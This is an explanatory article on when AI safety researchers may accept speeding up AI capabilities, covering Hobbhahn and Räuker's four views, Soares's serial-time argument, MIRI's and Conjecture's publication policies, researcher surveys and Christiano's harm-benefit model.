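# When AI safety researchers may advance AI capabilities

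## The question and the four views

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems, including systems far more capable than today's. They often study the same models and use the same training methods as the companies that build AI products, so their work can speed up the development of the technology whose risks worry them. They disagree about when, if ever, this is acceptable.

Suppose a safety researcher finds a training method that makes a language model both less likely to give harmful answers and better at the tasks people set it. She has to decide whether to use the method and whether to publish it. Publishing it would let every developer build better-behaved models, but it would also let all of them, including those who care little how their models behave, build stronger models sooner.

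Something close to this has already happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they rate highly. Researchers at AE Studio, a for-profit company with an alignment research programme, argue in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that RLHF made leading models less toxic and also so much more useful that competition pushed all the major developers to adopt it. They cite a 2022 paper from the AI developer Anthropic, which reported that such training improved large models but that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) lost some capability. A reader objected that rewarding helpfulness alone would probably have produced an even more capable model. If so, training for harmlessness made models less capable than they could have been, and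 developers could have had the capability gain without the safety gain.

In *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker sorted the positions on this kind of choice into four views. They wrote it in early 2022 for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On 15 February 2022 they posted a revised version, *How harmful are improvements in AI?*, on LessWrong, another forum where safety researchers debate.

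### Terms

AI acceleration means anything that makes more capable AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Hobbhahn and Räuker measure it by the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale, and they look mainly at acceleration from alignment work. Their examples are a researcher who stumbles on a more efficient way to train models, and an organisation that deliberately improves on the best existing systems and gives access only to people who care about safety.

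Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. (Hobbhahn and Räuker use a more demanding standard, "the broader goals of humanity".) Capabilities are what a system is able to do, whether or not it does what people want. Some writers use "capabilities" more loosely. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if the word means anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or a company, alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research. It would be a very small part, since faster chips, better programming libraries and new network architectures all advance capabilities and do nothing for alignment.

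The frontier, or state of the art, is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time. A non-aligned actor is a company, state or researcher not much concerned with AI safety. The term never refers to AI systems. Hobbhahn and Räuker admit that the category has no clear threshold. They give the example of the chip maker NVIDIA, which does some safety research but, they assume, focuses mainly on other things.

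The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have found the researcher's training method four months later, publishing it makes it available only four months sooner, but if nobody else was looking for it, publication may make it available years sooner. Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about the size of this effect, since nobody can observe what would have happened if she had not published.

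### The four views

The non-acceleration view was originally that accelerating AI is bad under all circumstances, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might be terrible. The revised version is milder and says that acceleration is bad until the safety questions have sufficient answers. A reader of the first version objected that everybody in AI safety thinks AGI might be terrible, so this belief doesn't distinguish the view from others. The reader suggested a more specific belief, that there will probably not be enough time to design aligned systems and that current technical approaches are very unlikely to produce them. This states the case better because it explains why a few months would matter.

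People who hold the side-effects view think that making the relevant systems safe requires working on frontier systems. Researchers who do this work will sometimes solve a problem that other labs have not met yet, such as how to prompt a language model or how to set up a cluster of processors efficiently, and the solution may speed others up a little. In Hobbhahn and Räuker's best case, aligned models reach state-of-the-art performance and everyone adopts them.

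On the control view, safety researchers can gain power over how AI is used by advancing the frontier. Whoever holds the crucial knowledge about algorithms or architectures can decide who else gets it. In the best case, safety-minded people could choose who gets the most capable models or the computing power to run them. One commenter added that if the leading research groups ever try to coordinate, a group at the frontier would be included and could argue for more spending on safety.

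The sooner-is-better view is that AI is likely to be good and should therefore come as early as possible. Hobbhahn and Räuker think this view follows from believing that the alignment questions already have good answers or will have them in time. They say the vast majority of effective altruists do not hold the view because many of those questions are still open.

The two authors place the views on a spectrum from no acceleration to total acceleration. They guessed in 2022 that most non-aligned laboratories sat between control and sooner-is-better, and that most safety-aware laboratories sat near the side-effects view, with a few at non-acceleration. The spectrum ranks the views by how much acceleration they tolerate, but it doesn't show their disagreement about secrecy. The best case for the side-effects view requires aligned models to spread to everyone, while the best case for the control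 view requires the strongest models to stay in a few hands. So the researcher with the new training method would publish it under the side-effects view and keep it secret under the control view. A strict opponent of acceleration would also keep it secret, and might not use it at all. Someone who thinks sooner is better would publish it for the capability gain alone.

Hobbhahn and Räuker mainly argue that the middle positions, the side-effects and control views, arise because non-aligned actors keep advancing the frontier whatever safety researchers do. If everyone in AI worked on alignment, they argue, non-acceleration would be the default. They found none of the first three views obviously superior and thought it "entirely plausible" that closer study would show that some considerations outweigh all the rest.

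### What the choice depends on

The original post names ten such considerations.

| Consideration | Which view it favours |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | Non-acceleration if alignment is very hard; side-effects or control if it is easier than expected, or easier in larger models |
| Influence of safety researchers on AI progress | Non-acceleration or control if large; side-effects if small |
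| Leaks | Non-acceleration if leaks are likely, especially over control |
| Adoption | Side-effects if most users choose models by performance and care less about safety |
| Pressure on others | Control if other developers would become more safety-minded in order to get access |
| Recklessness of others | Control, the more reckless they are |
| Timelines | Non-acceleration if transformative AI is near; side-effects or control if it is further off |
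| Geopolitics | Control if an unstable or ill-meaning state might otherwise come first |
| Type of research | Side-effects or control if the work has a clear route to better alignment; non-acceleration if it has none |
| Power of advanced AI | If very great: non-acceleration while alignment is unsolved, sooner-is-better after a solution |

The revised version adds the pull of success on talented people, which favours the control or side-effects view.

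Only the influence of safety researchers has a numerical estimate. Hobbhahn and Räuker searched a large archive of scientific papers for 2021 and found 533 results for AI safety keywords, compared with 35,000 to 47,000 for machine learning and AI in general. The safety share is therefore between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent, which they round to 1 in 100. They concede that funding or staff counts might be better measures. They also doubt that influence is proportional to size, because the safety community concentrates on the most advanced AI and may be unusually prone to speeding it up. Even a good estimate would not settle the main choice, because a large influence supports both non-acceleration and control, which recommend opposite conduct.

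A group that reaches a new state of the art can leak information without any theft, because it shows others that the result is feasible, and that may be enough to start them working on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, stopped publishing its results by default partly for this reason. EleutherAI, a group that releases open language models so that outsiders can study them, argued however that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI announced in 2020, came when the paper appeared, so an open copy would add little. A member of the group wrote under the revised post that its models were far behind the frontier and that alignment research likely to carry over to AGI may well need access to large language models. The reply was that whatever helps an aligned researcher can also help a non-aligned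 one.

The list treats the considerations one at a time, which is a weakness because they can interact. It counts recklessness as a reason for control, but a leaked method also does more damage when the people who pick it up are reckless. Recklessness therefore makes a lead more valuable and the attempt to get one more dangerous, and which effect is larger depends on how well the leader can keep secrets. The paper is more cautious on this point than its neutral conclusion suggests. It calls even controlled acceleration, done only to test safety techniques on stronger models, "already rather dangerous", and compares it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

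Hobbhahn and Räuker also list three biases. First, there is a lot of money in AI, and most of it goes to people who improve the state of the art. Second, rationalisation is easy, because a researcher can always tell herself that someone else would have found the technique anyway, which is hard or impossible to check. Third, some people are tired of bringing bad news, and "AI is good, we just need to make it safe" makes for more pleasant conversations than a prediction of catastrophe. Hobbhahn and Räuker think these biases matter much less than the considerations in the table, because founders, funders and colleagues discuss such decisions at length. This seems too relaxed, since all three biases push towards acceleration and the founders, funders and colleagues are exposed to them too.

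### How opinion is spread

*Anonymous advice*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, addresses a practical version of the question: should someone who wants to reduce AI risk take a job that also advances capabilities? Staff asked 22 people they considered especially well informed, and printed the eleven replies in full without names. On a rough count, three advise against such work by default, five lean towards accepting it under conditions, and three are in between. Even the three opponents allow exceptions, for example for work that a careful team keeps strictly private. None of the eleven wants AI sooner for its own sake. Because the staff chose people they knew to disagree with one another, and half did not reply, the count shows the range of informed opinion better than it shows how common each position is.

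Safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) showed another form of this split when asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Some named its support for the leading AGI companies, which they blamed for race dynamics, while others named its advocacy of a pause they considered unhelpful.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a larger survey, which AE Studio ran in the spring of 2024. AE Studio recruited nearly all of the roughly 125 alignment researchers through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, first for themselves and then as they thought the community as a whole would. About 70 per cent somewhat or strongly disagreed that researchers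 should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. About 65 per cent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents predicted that the community would be considerably more hostile to advancing capabilities than it was.

More than 60 per cent of the same sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Together, these shares imply that at least about 30 per cent of respondents both want AI slowed and reject a ban on alignment work that might speed it up. Hobbhahn and Räuker's main claim would lead us to expect this combination, because a person can want everyone to slow down and still think that abstaining alone achieves little. AE Studio similarly interprets the result to mean that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work is unlikely to add much.

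The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how much risk respondents would accept, because the wording specified only "some probability". Someone who accepts a one-in-a-hundred risk of a small speed-up could still oppose nearly everything the control view recommends. Two respondents told AE Studio that the statements about capabilities were unclear.

One commenter also questioned who had answered the survey. He or she had given up partway through, finding it long and badly phrased in places, and expected a little-known company to attract mostly junior people who were only loosely involved in the field and put a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the sample had funding for their alignment work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio's fuller write-up, also lists OpenAI, Anthropic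 and Redwood Research among the respondents' employers, and reports that 18 per cent described themselves as leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. These figures rebut the claim that the respondents were outsiders. They are weaker evidence that the respondents were senior, because only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more, most were under 30, and an employer was listed even if only one respondent worked there.

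More recent polls are much smaller. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a policy scale and a personal conduct scale. Of the 39 people who voted on policy, 60 per cent wanted a pause now, a pause after some trigger, or no AGI ever, and 5 per cent wanted to accelerate AI in a safer American laboratory. Of the 27 who voted on personal conduct, between 67 and 74 per cent thought it acceptable to work at an AI laboratory, and about half of those accepted capabilities work there. In a companion poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 voters also approved of safety jobs at both safer and less safe laboratories, and supported a global pause most strongly.

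With so few volunteers, the percentages could easily differ in another sample. But the pattern matches AE Studio's data, with more tolerance for individual work that may speed AI up than for policies meant to do so. Denkenberger suggests that part of the gap comes from the wording, because the question about conduct asked what is permissible, while the question about policy asked what would be best.

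## Non-acceleration as the default

The non-acceleration view has a strict form and a presumptive form. The strict form forbids safety researchers from speeding up AI for any reason. The presumptive form allows exceptions, but only when the case for them is overwhelming. The researcher with the new training method would have to show that its safety benefits outweigh the earlier arrival of stronger models, and a merely plausible argument would not be enough.

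Hardly anyone defends the strict form. One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a forum post by the alignment company Conjecture, called it "extremely weird" to avoid everything that has some bad effect, however large its benefits. Among the experts who replied to 80,000 Hours, Expert 5 comes closest to the strict form. This expert sees no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and so considers it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release models or code, or attract new companies by making AI look profitable. But Expert 5 would let people take AI jobs at companies that stay behind the frontier and keep their research closed.

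Others hold the presumptive form outright. Expert 7 would be sceptical of capabilities research by default, but thinks some is worth doing for a big payoff elsewhere. Expert 9 calls it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI on the grounds that stronger models allow better experiments or that a friendly developer ought to get there first, but concedes that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities. Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when it stopped publishing by default. His *Request* (2023) asks people to stop pushing the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake", but explicitly exempts advances that are an unwelcome by-product of alignment research. His default therefore allows some of the same work as the side-effects view.

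### The serial-time argument

Soares argues that even a short speed-up could be disastrous. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working at once can do 900 of them in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them, because each step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away and someone's project brings it forward by two years, the four problems will still be unsolved when it arrives, even if that project also completed the other 900 person-years. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks such projects usually add alignment work that many people could have shared, and reduce the time left for problems that must be solved step by step.

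Soares thinks that observing how current models behave is easy to divide among many people, while building a theory of minds and how they pursue goals is not. His *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* for MIRI already called precisely naming the alignment problem a likely "serial challenge", because researchers must clear up some confusions before they can clear up others. It also explains why capabilities might not need the same slow work. Human intelligence evolved without any model guiding the process, so developers may be able to reach AGI by large-scale trial and error. But humans ended up with goals that only roughly match what evolution selected for, and Soares fears a similar mismatch between developers and their systems.

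The 26-year example depends on AGI arriving close to when the work would be finished. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the work would come too late anyway. Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long the work will take, it is better to argue that each lost year increases the probability that the work comes too late.

Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey gives an example in which every year counts. A problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or 10 years with it, and humanity lasts five years after AGI arrives before someone destroys the world. If progress adds up linearly, researchers solve a twentieth of the problem in each year before arrival and a tenth in each year after it. The five years after arrival yield half the solution, so they need to do the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years. If someone brings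 AGI forward by one year, they have only nine:

9/20 + 5/10 = 19/20

The missing twentieth would take another half a year with AGI available, and by then it is too late.

By these numbers, a year before arrival is worth as much as half a year afterwards, so a speed-up would be worthwhile if it added more than six months after arrival for each year it removed before. Neither Expert 3 nor Soares expects a speed-up to achieve this. Soares expects little time near the end, because several groups will make the same discoveries, developers will have published most of the key ideas, and computer security is poor.

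Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, rejects the premise that alignment progress is serial while capabilities progress is easy to divide. In a comment under Conjecture's post, he says Soares "doesn't really present any evidence or argument" for it. This is a little harsh, since Soares does appeal to the history of science, for instance to the years of largely solitary work behind general relativity. But such cases show only that some theories took a long time, not that alignment needs a theory of that kind or that capabilities research never does.

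In *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 307th expects alignment work to look much like ordinary AI work, and doubts that people can solve the problem by theorising apart from any particular system. If so, the years before AGI are worth less than Expert 3 assumes. Suppose the problem would take 100 years to solve without AGI and 10 with it. Losing a year before AGI arrives would then add only about five weeks of work afterwards. The serial-time argument is strongest for people who think useful theory is possible now, as MIRI did in 2018.

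### The burden of proof

Conjecture's argument, which doesn't depend on any particular view of alignment research, starts from the claim that anyone who thinks unaligned AGI has more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe should see speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. An obviously bad act can still be necessary, as theft sometimes is, but people usually demand strong evidence that it was. Conjecture thinks capabilities work needs especially close scrutiny because it brings investment, prestige and attention, which give people more reason to look for arguments in its favour and lead them to find those arguments sooner, whether or not they are right. A single group can also go ahead without consulting anyone, so the most optimistic group may decide for all. Developers also have no theory of which capabilities are safe in which model, and Conjecture compares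 each advance to rolling a die that is weighted more heavily against us every time.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thinks this gets the incentives wrong for the people the post addresses. He says that plenty of people in the wider world argue for capabilities, but hardly anyone has put effort into persuading safety researchers to advance them, and many have urged caution. Another comment in the thread lists motives that push alignment researchers away from capabilities work, including discomfort at contributing to a possible catastrophe and social pressure to work on safety. AE Studio's survey gives this some support, because its respondents expected other alignment researchers to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were. Conjecture answered Shah that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too, and that many of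 them work at companies that build advanced AI. Shah replied that he would have accepted a narrower warning that researchers should worry about bias if capabilities work brings status in their circles.

That narrower warning seems right, especially for people whose salary or reputation depends on the work they are defending. It is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm a given project does. Without that estimate, nobody can say when the case for the project has become overwhelming.

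### Whether small early gains compound

Conjecture argues that a slight increase in progress early on can bring catastrophe "significantly earlier", because progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out. It illustrates this with two rising curves, one of which gets a small early lift and reaches the level of the first lethal AGI well before the other.

On an exponential curve this doesn't follow. Suppose capability doubles every *T* months and a new method raises it by a fraction *g*. The field then reaches every later level sooner by

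*T* × log₂(1 + *g*)

With a doubling time of six months, a 10 per cent gain brings the threshold forward by 0.1375 × 6 months, or about 25 days, regardless of when the discovery is made. If the threshold is ten years away, 20 further doublings will make the absolute gap between the two curves about a million times larger, but the gap will still be 10 per cent and the field will still be 25 days ahead. If another laboratory would have found the same method four months later, the curves meet again at that point and the threshold date does not change.

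Shah made this objection, writing that if capabilities grow exponentially, thinking about compounding adds nothing, and one need only estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. He also pointed out that the "small" lift in Conjecture's graph equals the progress that everyone else combined makes in at least a third of the time left until catastrophe. To have an effect that large, a researcher would need something like a training method that matched GPT-3's performance with the computing power used for its predecessor, GPT-2.

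Conjecture replied that it had meant the graph only as an aid to intuition. It said that people at the bottom of the curve can't see how large a step is, and that one that looks small may turn out to be big. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. At 20 per cent growth a year, this becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years, while the same discovery made ten years later adds only $2 billion. Shah asked why the discovery should have the same dollar value at both dates. A method that makes training 10 per cent cheaper saves more money when the field spends more, and if its value grows as fast as the field does, the advantage of finding it early disappears. Conjecture may well be right that people misjudge the size of a step, but that claim is separate from the one about compounding.

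Other growth models could support the original claim. One commenter suggested hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as capability rises. In a simple version, where the growth rate is proportional to the level of capability, capability becomes infinite at a definite date, and a 10 per cent gain removes about 9 per cent of the time left before it. That is nearly eleven months if the date is ten years away and about 33 days if it is one year away, so early gains do matter more. Early discoveries also matter more if they permanently raise the growth rate, for example because impressive results attract investors, as Conjecture thinks they do. A growth rate 1 per cent higher saves about 36 days over ten years but less than four days over one.

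The thread contains only weak evidence on which model is right. A contributor from AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies progress, reported that in unpublished data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to change the rate of progress afterwards. This counts against a permanent rise in the growth rate. But the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had analyzed it with rigorous statistics. It also mostly covered exponential trends, so it was unlikely to reveal hyperbolic growth. Christiano expects early gains to fade. He finds it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the final date forward by only half a year, because building hardware, training people and developing products also take time.

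If AI systems take over much of AI research, the case for hyperbolic growth becomes much stronger, because better systems would then produce better systems faster. In an open letter reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), employees of the leading laboratories warn of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate in this way beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Conjecture's claim is wrong for the curve it drew in 2023, but it may be right for a period in which AI does much of the research.

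### The view in practice

Few researchers can avoid every finding that might help capabilities, so organisations that take the view seriously have mostly tried to control what they publish. Under MIRI's policy of November 2018, most results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI gives two analogies to explain why it can't sort its results into safe and dangerous ones. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, guarantees that errors in a computation stay within known limits but doesn't make computers faster. If alignment theory turns out to be like that, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. But the theory might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though nobody needs it to build an image classifier. Researchers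 can't tell in advance which kind of insight they have, and finding out may take years.

MIRI also had a psychological reason for the policy. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them have an idea first and worry about its effects later, before releasing it.

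Hobbhahn and Räuker list short timelines as a reason for non-acceleration, but short timelines weaken the case for MIRI's policy of keeping new theory secret. If current deep learning is already close to AGI, new theory has little time to influence capabilities research, so secrecy prevents less harm. MIRI kept the policy because its staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares didn't want a plan that was safe only if timelines were short.

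Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's experiment with withholding research would be useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences. There is still little data. 307th quotes an insider's remark that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security) and should have shared more. A commenter on the same post attributes MIRI's loss of its leading place in the AI safety debate partly to how little it had published since the mid-2010s. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that he couldn't tell who was right because he didn't know the secrets. Outsiders generally have trouble judging non-publication because they can see its drawbacks but not what it prevents.

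Conjecture's more detailed *Internal Infohazard Policy* defines an "infohazard" as information that would bring AGI closer if it spread. The company expects some of its alignment work to produce such information, so the policy restricts disclosure rather than the research itself. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only named groups may know about a private one. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities is secret by default. Making a private project public requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job. The policy even treats revealing the company's interest in a published technique for training networks faster as hazardous, because this would draw attention to the technique.

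The company is strict because small individual risks of a leak add up. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. The company also acknowledges the drawback of secrecy. It estimates that 99 per cent of ideas are useful only for prompting other people's thinking, so they have no value unless they are shared.

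Conjecture also claims that silence about chain-of-thought prompting drastically slowed progress. In this technique, the user gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step, which improves its answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, knew about the technique for a few years before it spread. A commenter disagreed, saying that the idea was an obvious one to try on mathematical problems, that people inside the laboratories had often discussed it, and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit, which would mean the delay had almost no effect.

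In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) instead try to measure capabilities externalities, which are gains in general capabilities that come from pursuing a safety goal. A safety score can improve because a method makes the model safer, or merely because the model has become more capable overall. They think the effect on safety is unclear in the second case, since a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage. They therefore ask researchers to report measurements of both the safety goal and something that tracks general capability, such as image classification accuracy. They say research should at least improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and as a further precaution they recommend avoiding capabilities externalities altogether.

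Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike its training data. Ordinary image classifiers get better at this as they become more accurate, but some methods improve detection with hardly any change in accuracy, so at least in this case researchers can improve safety without advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty. Greater accuracy is a gain in capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also warn that training models on people's preferences can amount to making the models smarter, because users prefer smarter models.

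They disagree with researchers who say that studying long-term problems requires stronger models. Many neglected problems don't require them, they argue, and the rest of the field will build them anyway. This argument is convincing as long as there is enough good work to do without stronger models. It is weaker for dangers that appear only in the most capable systems, because researchers who wait for others to build those systems will start late. The measurements also show only whether a method makes today's model more capable, not whether it will give someone else an idea, which was MIRI's main worry. Soares would still object to the weaker standard, because a project can improve the balance between safety and capabilities and still use up serial time.

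### The view in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the most prominent supporters of slowing AI were asking for limits that would bind everyone. MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach in 2024, and one supporter of the change reasoned that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down capabilities work. The serial-time argument also supports binding limits when AGI seems near, because personal restraint can't delay AGI long enough for 25 years of theory. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025), 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

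The laboratory employees' letter of 2026 makes a more modest request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of pacing AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to quit their job or set aside their own research, and it explains that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported similar calls from the companies, and noted that these calls come from the people with the strongest incentives to keep racing. The state legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Conjecture's warning about incentives seems to apply here, since a company that asks for a general slowdown gives up nothing until somebody imposes one.

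*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, favors a worldwide pause now but is less certain that a partial pause would be good. Personal abstention still has supporters, though there is little evidence of this apart from Denkenberger's small poll. Critics of the laboratories still cite Conjecture's post, as in a September 2025 essay that describes Anthropic's leading researchers as moderate accelerationists.

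### The charge of status quo bias

307th argues specifically against personal abstention because, unlike a government ban, it removes only the people who worry about AI risk. The companies would carry on with less cautious staff and hire fewer alignment researchers, and researchers outside the companies would have less access to computing power and leading models. Abstention might even make a government pause less likely, because officials listen to prominent AI researchers, and fewer of those researchers would be worried about risk. Some commenters doubted this last point. One argued that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI researchers who warn of catastrophe, are credible partly because they do not work for the leading companies. 307th replied that they owe their standing to published capabilities research, which the safety community now discourages.

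In the comments, 307th attributes the appeal of withdrawal to status quo bias. People feel responsible for a problem once they do something connected with it, such as working on capabilities, but not for the consequences of staying away. Fear adds to this, 307th says, by making uncertain harms seem likely and uncertain benefits doubtful. A person will believe that one published paper may hasten catastrophe, yet dismiss the idea that a worried researcher inside a laboratory lends credibility to the cause.

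By "status quo bias", 307th means a tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. The name is not quite right, since people who want a moratorium don't want AI to continue on its present course. Some researchers may well have this bias, but it doesn't show that their estimates are wrong, just as Conjecture's remarks about money and prestige don't show that the other side's are. Byrnes suggested that some people may instead follow a moral rule like the doctor's "first, do no harm". He also rejected 307th's claim that critics of the laboratories admit, when pressed, that the laboratories may be reducing the risk. He said many of these critics are very confident that the world would be better off if OpenAI and its rivals had never existed.

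Byrnes accepts most of the drawbacks on 307th's list but not the advice to stop thinking about timelines. Some projects speed up AI negligibly and do a lot for safety, while others speed it up a lot and do little for safety, and a researcher who has decided in advance to ignore timelines can't tell them apart. He recommends judging each case separately and reassessing it after the decision. For example, someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what she is actually working on and whether her colleagues are changing her views more than she is changing theirs.

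Byrnes thinks silence is clearly right for ideas that, if correct, developers are bound to discover on the way to AGI. He keeps such an idea to himself, perhaps continues to work on it, and discusses it freely once someone else has published it. On the serial-time argument, even this silence delays alignment work that has to be done in sequence, because no other alignment researcher can build on the idea until then. Byrnes says he never finds out whether these decisions were correct, but he still thinks deciding case by case is far better than a blanket policy.

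## Acceleration accepted as a side effect of safety research

Judging projects one at a time, as Byrnes recommends, requires some idea of how much safety research speeds up AI. People who hold the side-effects view think it usually does so very little. Their argument has four steps:

1. The systems that could cause a catastrophe will resemble the frontier systems that come just before them.
2. Researchers therefore have to try their safety methods on frontier systems, or on models close to them.
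3. Some of the methods that work will also make these systems more useful, which speeds up AI.
4. The speed-up does far less harm than the safety gain does good.

Conjecture opposes this argument but partly supports its starting point. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, it says that AI didn't have to develop into large, general language models, and that a field built on small specialised networks would have been safer. But it also thinks GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the field on its present path by drawing attention to scale. Someone who regrets that path can still expect the dangerous systems to come from it.

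The need to test on frontier systems is easier to dispute. RLHF supports it, because small models lost some capability when trained this way, and a researcher who had tested only those would have expected developers to reject the method. But Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey points out that much alignment research doesn't especially need the most capable models. This includes theory and interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. The argument can therefore excuse acceleration only in research that needs such models.

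The argument also does not cover people who push the frontier on purpose. Christiano considers deliberate acceleration a much bigger issue than the side effects of safety work, and Conjecture replied that deliberate acceleration was its biggest worry too. The two disagree less about side effects than the tone of the debate suggests.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano told Conjecture that a useful version of its argument would need numbers. His comment, written in 2023, offers a simple model with three quantities:

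- *A* is the number of researchers who work on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano puts it at 1 or 10 per cent, depending on the definition.
- *B* is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing projects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10 per cent.
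- *C* is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month. He guesses 10.

In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. They also bring capabilities forward by *A* × *B* months, and each of those months does as much harm as *C* months of safety progress do good. So:

harm / benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*

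If *A* is 10 per cent, a month of safety work brings capabilities forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. That cancels three days of safety progress, or 10 per cent of the benefit. If *A* is 1 per cent, the harm is 1 per cent of the benefit.

*C* is greater than 1 because if powerful AI arrives a month sooner, everything else that reduces the risk also loses a month. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of preparation, losing a month of all ten does ten times as much harm as losing a month of safety research. Christiano thinks *C* used to be much lower, because the world was doing little useful preparation, and he expects it to rise as the world responds to AI. Anyone who accepts the serial-time argument would already put *C* well above 10.

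Christiano regards *B* as the main disagreement. Other people in the safety community seem to him to put it at about 1, and at about 10 when they count only "good alignment work". With *C* at 10, these values change the result completely:

| | Harm as a share of the benefit if *A* = 1% | If *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| *B* = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| *B* = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

A value of 10 means that a safety researcher speeds up capabilities ten times as much as she would if she were trying to. This could be true if alignment requires a deep understanding of how AI systems work that capabilities researchers lack and rarely look for. MIRI had the same possibility in mind when it compared alignment theory to probability theory.

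Christiano says that *B* = 1 would make side effects worth thinking about, and *B* = 10 would make them a major consideration in choosing projects. These judgements are milder than the right-hand column of the table because he thinks the simple model exaggerates the harm. In the model, safety research is a tenth of everything that makes AI safer, but capabilities research is everything that brings AI closer. Christiano would put capabilities research below 30 per cent of the total, since better hardware, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people also bring AI closer. Multiplying by 0.3 lowers his range for the harm from 1 to 10 per cent of the benefit to 0.3 to 3 per cent, and his personal estimate is about 1 per cent. On that estimate, *B* = 1 would raise the harm to 10 per cent of the benefit, and *B* = 10 would make them equal.

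Christiano also argues that if safety researchers gave up 30 per cent of their possible topics to avoid side effects, they would lose much more than 30 per cent of their output, because they would crowd into the remaining topics, get in each other's way and run into diminishing returns. He guesses that this would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling everything down by 30 per cent. The top of that range would be a loss of 120 per cent, which is impossible, so the figure is better read as a rough indication that the loss would be large.

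Even without the multiplier, his numbers imply that avoiding these topics loses more than it gains. If the abandoned topics cause all the side effects, giving them up loses at least 30 per cent of the value of safety research and recovers at most 10 per cent. With *C* at 10, avoidance is worthwhile only if *B* is above 0.3 when *A* is 10 per cent, or above 3 when *A* is 1 per cent. Christiano does agree that, all else equal, researchers should choose the topic that speeds up AI least.

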